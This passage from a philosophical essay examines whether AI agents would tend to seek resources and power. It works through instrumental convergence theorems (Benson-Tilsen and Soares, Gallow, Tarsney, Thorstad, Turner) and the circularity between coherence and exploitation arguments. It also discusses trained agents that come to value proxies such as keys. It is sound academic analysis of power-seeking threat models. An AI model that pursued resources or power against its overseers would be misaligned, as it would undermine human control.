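### Energy from a region nobody cares about

Benson-Tilsen and Soares model resources more directly. They divide the universe into separate regions, and the agent's utility is the sum of the values it assigns to each region's outcome. What the agent can do in a region depends on the resources it uses there, and its actions can consume or produce resources. They argue that resources are never detrimental, because having them only adds to what an agent can do. The agent's utility doesn't depend on the resources it holds, so no agent in the model can dislike having them.

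Suppose an agent can take resources from a region whose condition doesn't matter to it, without any lasting loss and without disturbing its best plan elsewhere. Then at least one of its best strategies involves acting there to gain resources. This holds even if the resources are useless, but in that case the agent could do equally well by leaving them alone. If the resources would let it do better than it ever could without them, every one of its best strategies involves taking some, and only this stronger result shows that the agent wants them.

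The same conclusion holds if the agent cares somewhat about the region, as long as the improvement elsewhere matters more to it than any difference in the region's condition could.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the results with a universe made of digits. Every region contains the same number of digits, each of which is 0, 1 or burnt. The agent can burn a digit to get one unit of energy, and spend one unit to change a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. They show that it will burn all the digits, or all but one, in a region it doesn't care about if the other regions contain enough 0s to use up the energy.

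That condition means the agent doesn't already have enough. Suppose there are two regions of five digits each. The one the agent cares about reads 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, and the other is still unburnt. The agent burns two digits and uses the energy to change both 0s to 1s. It has no use for the three unburnt digits, so it would lose nothing if someone else took them. The model therefore shows when an agent will want another unit of energy, but not that it always will.

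Tarsney objects that results of this kind depend on detailed assumptions about the environment, such as how it is divided into regions and how resources produce more resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their model is simple. It treats the agent as separate from its environment and able to find the best strategy, whereas a real system with limited computing power might never discover that the energy was available.

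### Gallow's objections

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also draws an agent's goals at random but finds no general bias towards acquiring resources. He first objects that Bostrom infers what an agent will pursue from what would be valuable for it to have. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his goals, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Similarly, a machine whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and gather resources, because that would delay the milk.

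A common reply is that acquiring resources would cost a superintelligent machine very little. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about the machine's desires. That assumption is unjustified if intelligence can be combined with any goal.

The billionaire and milk examples don't count against the resource premise itself, because in both cases more than the money changes. Gallow would presumably be glad to find a billion dollars in his bank account, and would mind if a trader took some of it. But the examples do count against the prediction that machines will remove their inconsistencies, since doing that also takes time and effort.

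His formal results are a more direct threat. He assumes that we expect every possible world to satisfy the machine's desires equally well, and that learning how much it likes one world gives us no information about how much it likes another. He then proves that in any single choice between two acts, the machine is as likely to prefer one as the other. Under these assumptions, for example, it is as likely to prefer leaving a coin on the ground as picking it up.

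A defender can reply that a coin is useful because of the choices it allows later, so considering only a single choice misses its value. Gallow also considers sequences of choices, and finds that random agents tend to prefer acts that lead to more choices. For example, suppose a machine can have either an apple now or a coin that it can later exchange for any one of five other fruits. If its desires for the six fruits are independent draws from the same distribution, it takes the coin five times out of six, because each fruit is equally likely to be its favorite.

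But gaining coins and gaining choices don't always go together. A coin in a town with no shops leads to no further choices. In Gallow's own example, a player can stop safely at any point or take another turn at Russian roulette. Surviving a turn leads to another choice, so a random agent tends to keep playing, although this puts its life at risk. He also points out that having more options isn't always an advantage, because choosing among them takes effort and other people may resent someone who has many more than they do.

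### Does it matter how the agent got there?

Gallow and Tarsney disagree mostly about what counts as an outcome. In the example with the building site, a library is the same outcome whether or not the agent took the budget. Gallow thinks real decisions aren't like this, because a real agent could care which act it performed. He therefore treats a library obtained with the budget and a library obtained without it as different worlds, which the agent may value differently.

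Neither set of lotteries then contains the other, so Tarsney's first two propositions no longer apply. Suppose the building site has six possible outcomes, three with the budget and three without, and the agent's utilities for them are independent draws from the same normal distribution. The agent now accepts the budget only about 56% of the time. It still has a slight bias towards the budget because the budget gives it more control. This fits another of Gallow's results, that random agents tend to prefer acts that leave less to chance.

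The effect is more damaging in the diner's case. Mushroom with ten pennies and mushroom with nine are different worlds. If the diner's desires for these worlds are independent, it is as likely to prefer nine pennies as ten. On these assumptions, the resource premise is false for half of all agents.

Defenders of convergence can reasonably say that goals are seldom so disorderly. Someone who loves libraries when the budget paid for the campaign will usually love them when it didn't. We could model this by letting the agent value the building and the budget separately. An agent that values the library at 1 and the park at 0.4 gains 0.08 from the budget's effects, so it accepts the budget unless its dislike of having it outweighs that gain.

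This seems a better description of most agents we know, and it restores most of Tarsney's conclusion when agents have only weak feelings about the resource itself. But it adds an assumption about what agents want. Gallow holds that we should study AI systems to learn what they desire, rather than decide in advance which desires are natural.

Gallow also warns that convergence can become trivial. If power means the ability to pursue your ends effectively without giving anything up, power is bound to be useful, but so is any ability you can have on those terms, including the ability to dance the Macarena. Tarsney replies that his definition doesn't depend on the agent's ends, and that his propositions imply that agents will accept real risks to get more power. This is a good defence of the propositions as mathematics, but applying them to money also requires showing that money expands what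 the agent can do in every direction, and Tarsney admits to idealizing on that point.

### Helping with a goal and pursuing it

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, draws a distinction similar to Gallow's. He separates Goal Realization, the claim that some things would make many different goals more likely to succeed, from Goal Pursuit, the claim that many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Bostrom's definition includes the inference from the first to the second, and Thorstad thinks this inference fails because agents usually have several goals.

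Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, and he wants to receive his salary. But he wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. So the usefulness of money doesn't show that an agent will pursue it by every available means.

Different exploitation arguments need different parts of the instrumental convergence thesis. To show that a diner's cyclic preferences have harmed it, we need only show that it would be better off with the penny, which is close to Goal Realization. Thorstad, for example, would rather have his full salary than lose $60 of it, whether or not he would rob a bank for more. To predict that an AI system will protect itself from money pumps, we need something closer to Goal Pursuit. The system must want the money enough to work to keep it, and its other goals must not get in the way, as a wish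 to please customers may have done in Claudius's shop.

Thorstad also criticizes theorems that count possible goals, focusing on a 2021 paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They take an agent's rewards for different states and consider every way of rearranging them. They prove, roughly, that keeping more options open is at least as likely to be best under most rearrangements, and they conjecture that such agents will tend to accumulate resources. Thorstad replies that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearranged ones. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a possible agent, but he wasn't equally likely to become that agent, and listing more crimes he could have committed wouldn't make him more likely to commit one.

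The objection also applies to Tarsney's assumption that exchanging the utilities of outcomes leaves their probability unchanged. Tarsney would reply that the assumption represents our ignorance, not how anyone builds AI systems. He says he gives no argument for treating the goals of actual systems as random. His results are therefore most useful to someone who knows nothing about a system's goals, and less useful to someone who knows how its developers trained it.

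Training can make a system want a resource without the system reasoning about means and ends. Thorstad describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. The agent also developed the goal of collecting keys, and where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. The resource premise would be true of this agent and its keys, but their usefulness for opening chests was not why it wanted them. Training can also teach a system to handle money well without valuing it, so a resource's usefulness is only part of the evidence about whether a trained system wants it.

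### Most agents and the agent that trades

Even if nearly all agents want pennies, we can't assume the same of an agent that has just paid a penny to go round a cycle of toppings, because agents that complete the cycle may be unusual in other ways.

In a hypothetical population of 1,000 machines, 950 want pennies. Ten of these have cyclic preferences among toppings, and the seller leads them round the cycle. The other 940 have consistent preferences and refuse at least one of the trades. Of the 50 machines that have no use for pennies, 40 don't care about toppings either and accept every trade, while the other ten care about toppings and refuse at some point. So 50 machines complete the cycle, and 40 of them have lost nothing they wanted. A seller who assumed that all 50 wanted pennies, because 95% of machines do, would be wrong about four in five.

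These figures are invented, and others would give a different answer. If 200 of the 950 machines, instead of ten, had cyclic preferences, five out of six machines that completed the cycle would be worse off. Evidence that most agents want a resource therefore has to be combined with evidence about how common cyclic preferences are, or with some sign that the particular agent would mind the loss.

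## Is the reasoning circular?

The reasoning is circular if someone uses exploitation arguments and convergence arguments to supply each other's premises. The premise of an exploitation argument is that an agent wants some resource, and the conclusion is that the agent will maximize expected utility if it is capable enough. Convergence arguments go from maximizing expected utility to wanting resources.

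### The circle in the texts

Omohundro's early work contains both arguments. In a talk published by Self-Aware Systems (2007), he said that self-improvement "tries to eliminate irrationalities and vulnerabilities", meaning places where a system could suffer a loss or even die. He argued that once this process has made a system rational, we can predict its behaviour by asking which actions would most increase its expected utility. His 2008 paper follows the same order, with utility functions first and the drive to acquire resources last. But a system that repairs itself to avoid losing resources must already mind losing them. Omohundro could answer that a system starts with a rough wish for resources, which rationality then makes more precise, but that wish would need its own explanation.

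Tarsney's proofs require agents to maximize expected utility. He calls this "undeniably a substantive assumption", although it concerns how an agent pursues its goals and not what those goals are. In a footnote he considers justifying it with the exploitation argument, which says that agents that don't maximize expected utility suffer sure losses, so any process that optimizes agents will penalize the losses and eliminate the behaviour. He is sceptical of this argument and simply assumes that agents maximize expected utility.

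Thorstad notices the same dependence in other people's work. Many arguments that agents will pursue whatever is useful to them assume that AI systems have goals and optimize for them, often by something like maximizing expected utility. He says this assumption may not be obvious, but sets the issue aside to make a different objection.

So neither Tarsney nor Thorstad argues in a circle. The trouble comes when someone else combines two claims:

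- If a capable agent wants a resource, it will maximize expected utility.
- If an agent maximizes expected utility, it will want the resource.

Even if both claims are true, they are also true of a capable machine that does neither of these things. To show that a machine does both, a defender needs an independent reason to believe that it does one of them.

### Agents with no best option

A defender might hope that even an inconsistent agent would want more resources, because resources give it more to choose from. In Tarsney's framework, a set of options is as valuable as the agent's favourite option in it, so adding options never lowers the set's value.

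The diner with cyclic preferences has no such favourite. Suppose a shop sells mushroom and onion slices for one penny each and pineapple slices for two, and the diner has no use for change. With one penny, the diner buys mushroom, which it prefers to onion. With two pennies, it can afford any of the three, and whichever it picks, it prefers one of the others. It does better than it would have with one penny if it picks pineapple, and worse if it picks onion, so the second penny has no definite value to it.

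The diner will even pay to have fewer options. In Gustafsson's version of the pump, it gives the seller a penny to stop trading. An expected utility maximizer that wanted pennies would never do this.

More money can also be a disadvantage in the pump built on Allais's choices. The person in this pump pays one penny to move the switch to the $5 million option before the coin toss, and another to move it back if the toss goes their way. Suppose they have only one penny and can't borrow against the prize. They can't afford to move the switch back after the toss, so they end up with a 45% chance of $5 million, which before the toss they preferred to a 50% chance of $1 million. With two pennies, they would have ended up with the 50% chance of $1 million, so if they foresaw this, they would throw the second penny away before the toss.

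We can't infer from the usefulness of pennies that both agents like having them, because Tarsney's proofs don't cover the agents that exploitation arguments are meant to correct. Both agents may still like having pennies, as many people do.

### Weaker assumptions about means and ends

Wanting the means to an end usually requires much less than maximizing expected utility. Someone who wants a slice of pizza that costs a penny has a reason to want the penny, no matter how erratically they choose between gambles.

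We can adapt Tarsney's second proposition, about resources that help with every end, to such people. To benefit from such a resource, an agent needs only to have a best lottery, prefer any shift of probability towards better outcomes, and carry out the plan it chooses. It can meet all three conditions and still violate independence.

These weaker assumptions justify the resource premise without circularity, but mainly for agents that the two pumps cannot exploit. The pump for Allais's preferences exploits only people who abandon their plans, and for them the second penny could be a disadvantage. Someone who carries out their plans will pay one penny to move the switch and then leave it alone. The diner has no best option when all three toppings are available, so it fails an earlier condition.

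### Consistent about most things

An agent's preferences may be cyclic in one area and orderly elsewhere. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Katja Grace, describes an agent that prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces and quinces to apples, but prefers any fruit to nothing. If money buys fruit, losing money leaves this agent with less fruit, and it wants all three kinds.

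The agent can reach this conclusion without having a favourite fruit. Suppose each piece costs a penny and the agent prefers any three pieces to any two. Then anything it could buy with three pennies is better than anything it could buy with two, so it has a reason to want the third penny even if it can't decide how to spend it. This argument requires the agent to care more about the number of pieces than the kind. If it prefers one quince to two apples, some one-penny purchases are better than some two-penny purchases, and the comparison no longer shows that it wants the extra penny.

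Most people with a few cyclic preferences are probably like this agent and still want money. But when the argument starts from an agent that is already mostly consistent, it only gives the agent a reason to remove a remaining inconsistency. It doesn't explain why the agent was mostly consistent in the first place.

Even that reason may not lead an agent to change its preferences. According to AI Impacts, an agent will reform itself only if it notices the inconsistency, faces a large enough risk of loss to make fixing it a priority, and can change its preferences. It also has to treat the loss as a reason to become consistent, instead of inferring that losing money is good.

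Grace expects reform to leave an agent much as it was, but less conflicted. Her example is a creature that is indifferent about trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one. She thinks it is more likely to settle on twelve than to develop a passion for the exact sequence of balls it happened to choose, or for something unrelated, such as riding a dolphin. If she is right, an agent that pays pennies to trade in a circle will probably keep valuing pennies and stop making the circular trades. This is plausible, but she offers it only as a hypothesis, and she adds that the pressure towards consistency may often be too weak to matter.

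### Survival of the thrifty

Selection could produce agents that keep their resources even if none of them reasons about means and ends. *Agency and Coherence*, an openly speculative essay, imagines a population of replicators with random reflexes. Some change situation A into B, B into C, and C back into A. Others never undo their own work, so they more reliably reach situations that help them reproduce, and they come to outnumber the rest. In a lifeless environment, inconsistent replicators would fall into traps only by chance, but consistent rivals can seek them out and exploit them. The essay adds that machine-learning models face less of this pressure because they usually train without rivals.

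In a comment on the essay, a reader points out that consistency can be slow. Suppose a consistent agent takes one unit of time for each step of a task, while a rival takes 0.99 units but makes a mistake on 1% of steps. If one mistake loses the race, the rival still wins more often than not in any race of up to 68 steps, because its chance of making no mistakes in 68 steps is 0.99⁶⁸, or about 50.5%. The calculation changes once the consistent agent can exploit its rival, but it has to survive until then.

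In 1992 Lawrence Blume and David Easley studied selection in markets more rigorously, modelling traders who repeatedly divide their wealth among assets, each following a rule that need not maximize anything. If all of them save the same share of their wealth, a trader who maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth, using the correct probabilities, eventually owns nearly all the wealth. But traders with other utility functions can disappear even if their beliefs are correct, and traders who don't maximize expected utility can survive.

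Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and bets on it pay even money. A gambler who values every dollar equally will stake everything on heads at every toss, because the expected gain is always positive. This gambler satisfies all the axioms of expected utility theory, but has a 0.6% chance of having any money left after ten tosses. A second gambler who stakes a fifth of their money on heads each time, out of habit, will typically turn $1 into about $7.50 over 100 tosses. The second gambler could have cyclic preferences among pizza toppings and still prosper, as long as nobody exploits those preferences to take much of their money.

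Alvaro Sandroni showed in 2000 that accurate beliefs matter more when traders choose how much to save. Among equally patient traders, the wealth goes to those who predict accurately. In 2006 Blume and Easley proved that patience and accuracy alone determine who survives if traders can bet on every state and the total supply of goods stays within fixed limits.

Suppose two traders start with equal wealth and bet against each other on a fair coin. Each divides its money between heads and tails in proportion to its beliefs. One correctly gives heads a probability of 50%, and the other gives it 60%. After 50 heads and 50 tails, the accurate trader has 7.7 times as much as the other. But if the accurate trader saves 96% of its wealth each round while the other saves 99%, the inaccurate trader finishes with 2.8 times as much.

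Blume and Easley also showed that the result can fail if there are states that nobody can bet on. A trader with false beliefs may then outlast one with accurate beliefs, for instance because its mistakes lead it to save more.

Sandroni's theorem and the 2006 results can't remove the circularity, because they assume that every trader maximizes expected utility and always wants to consume more. They show which beliefs survive among consistent agents. The 1992 results don't require consistent traders, but selection favours whatever behaviour makes wealth grow, and an agent can behave that way without being consistent about anything else.

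A trader whose share of the market shrinks to nothing may also continue to exist. Monks own very little, and monasteries have lasted for centuries. The number of running copies of a language model depends on the choices of developers and customers, not on how much money the model has accumulated.

Selection can also make agents want resources directly. *Contra “Strong Coherence”*, an essay on how agents form their values, observes that mammals came to value means to reproductive success for their own sake. A hungry animal wants food without working out that food will help it reproduce. An agent can therefore want a resource without maximizing expected utility, which avoids the circular reasoning. However, the want may be limited, since an animal that values food for its own sake can still have no use for more after a meal.

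### Systems that steer the world

John Wentworth, a researcher on the theory of agents, thinks we should care mainly about systems that steer some part of the world into a small range of states, which a rock doesn't do. He expects a system that wastes money or energy to steer the world less effectively than one that has the same resources and doesn't waste them.

In *Optimization at a Distance*, johnswentworth (2022) narrowed his interest to systems that optimize things far from themselves in space or time, as someone does when planning a party. When a reader asked about an agent that cares only about things very close to itself, johnswentworth replied that he probably didn't care about such an agent, which would "hang out in its tiny corner of the universe".

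It is reasonable to study only systems that don't waste resources, but this choice can turn the resource premise into a rule for classifying systems. If we count only those systems as relevant, then every relevant system conserves resources by definition. This doesn't help us predict whether the next AI system will be one of them.

The claim can still be a prediction if we measure steering separately from waste. We might test how reliably each system brings about the same result from many different starting points, then check whether the most reliable systems also waste the least. Wentworth acknowledges that his link between steering and avoiding waste is intuitive, not mathematical. The link also requires other things to be equal. A company that wastes half of its $1 billion budget still has $500 million to spend, and will usually have more influence than a careful company with $1 million.

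Systems also don't divide neatly into effective planners and rocks. A reader's comment on Wentworth's 2024 essay *Coherence of Caches and Agents* gives the example of Bob, who wants to get out of debt eventually but also to act with honour and integrity at all times. If Bob finds a wallet full of cash, he returns it. An observer who measured him by his bank balance would say he had thrown money away, although he may be very effective at other things and may even pay off his debts.

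The classification has some practical use. Once we know that a system avoids wasting computing power, we can learn what else it wants by observing what it will give up computing power to get. But we can't infer its preferences this way until we have learned that it avoids waste.

### Recognizing a resource without an agent

Wentworth also wants to identify agents from the physics of a system alone. He imagines being given a simulation of a world with unfamiliar physical laws and having to write a program that finds its resources. Exploitation arguments could then help us identify agents as the parts of the world that use those resources without waste.

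We normally recognize resources by looking at what agents want. People didn't treat coal as a resource until they found that it burned well enough to heat a house. If we also identify agents by how they use resources, the circularity reappears in the definitions. Wentworth's later essay *Distributed Decisions* calls this a major barrier to using the theorems to find agents.

The essay proposes a solution based on how distant decisions affect one another. A cashier in upstate New York doesn't need to know what is happening at station 13 of the company's assembly line in Shenzhen. But if that station spends an extra 10 cents on each item, the cashier needs to charge customers about 10 cents more. If the line shuts down for a day and makes 10,000 fewer items, the company's shops must sell 10,000 fewer. Nearly all the local detail is irrelevant elsewhere. Distant decisions depend mainly on a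 few totals, such as dollars spent and items made, and Wentworth suggests that these totals are, roughly, the resources.

We could in principle find such totals without knowing what anyone wants, by looking for the few quantities through which distant parts of a system affect one another. Wentworth had previously argued that information relevant at a distance passes through summaries of this kind, and that these summaries can be sums over local events. This would explain why resources are additive, a property that exploitation arguments often require.

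The fact that a resource adds up across many local decisions and affects distant ones doesn't explain why more of it is better, which *Distributed Decisions* lists as a separate requirement. A factory's total pollution also adds up across many local decisions, and it may affect distant ones if the company has to stay within a legal limit, but the company wants less of it. A caterer who has to deliver exactly 200 meals needs to know the total from every kitchen, but doesn't want more or fewer. An observer still can't tell money from pollution or meals without knowing what the agent wants.

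It also matters who controls the total. Fuel in an enemy's tank adds to the world's total but doesn't help the agent. One reader objected that resources get used up, whereas the summaries in Wentworth's theory matter because they persist over long distances. Wentworth said he shared most of these doubts. He thought a resource had to be more than a persistent summary, and that the missing conditions probably involved control or ownership, as well as additivity.

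### Consistency without money

In *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, Wentworth drops the resource and tests whether an agent is consistent about final outcomes. His example is a game in which a player changes a number over ten turns and scores only for the last number. From 23, the player can move to 22, 25 or 70, or stay at 23. Let *V*(*n*, *t*) be the best final score the player can reach from the number *n* at turn *t*. Then

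*V*(23, 5) = max{*V*(22, 6), *V*(23, 6), *V*(25, 6), *V*(70, 6)}

This must hold however many points each final number is worth, so a player's estimates that violate it are wrong under every scoring rule. An observer can find the mistake by looking at five entries, without knowing the player's goal or charging the player any money.

Wentworth applies the same idea to an agent that swaps a cookie for a carrot, a carrot for a pizza, and a pizza for a cookie. If every swap shows a strict preference, no set of values fits them all. If the agent may be indifferent, all three foods must have the same value. To exclude indifference, he suggests assuming that an agent with no preference chooses at random, so an agent that always swaps must prefer what it gets.

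That assumption partly replaces the resource premise, and it can also fail. Mazeika and colleagues found that when GPT-4o had no clear preference between two outcomes, it often chose the one labelled A. An agent with that habit could go round the cycle every time, even if it were indifferent among all three foods, as long as the new food was always labelled A.

The test also has to exclude preferences about what happens along the way. A utility function that rewards each step as it happens can make any set of values correct, so Wentworth's conditions restrict an agent only if it cares about outcomes at the end. He accepts this limit because he is interested in long-term planning. He doesn't have to assume that the agent wants money, but he still has to specify which outcomes count and when.

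### Consistent relative to a named resource

We can avoid the circularity by making the conclusion of an exploitation argument conditional. One example is the diner who pays a penny to trade through the toppings and end up back with the first one. The conclusion would be that if the diner cares only about their final holdings, makes no mistakes about the offers, and prefers more pennies to fewer, then no consistent ranking of toppings fits their trades. This is true whether or not the diner wants pennies, so it doesn't need support from instrumental convergence.

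On this reading, we can call an agent coherent only relative to a named resource or list of resources, and changing the list can change the verdict. Suppose a courier can reach a customer by a free road or pay a $5 toll and arrive 20 minutes sooner. If money is the only resource on the list, paying the toll is wasteful, because the courier could have made the same delivery for $5 less. If time is also on the list, paying may be sensible. Another courier, who spends no money but drives round a roundabout for 20 minutes, is wasteful only if time is on the list.

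With a longer list, we can therefore detect some kinds of waste and excuse others. We have to decide what is on the list before watching what the agent does, as with the tourist's taste for sightseeing. To say that the agent has harmed itself, we also need evidence that it wants what is on the list.

That evidence may differ from one resource to another. Suppose a language model writes 10,000 words of reasoning to answer a question it could have answered equally well in 100. It has followed a dominated strategy with respect to computing power, and its owner pays for the waste. But if its training rewarded only correct answers, the training gave it no direct incentive to save computing power, and the extra 9,900 words may not have used up anything it values.
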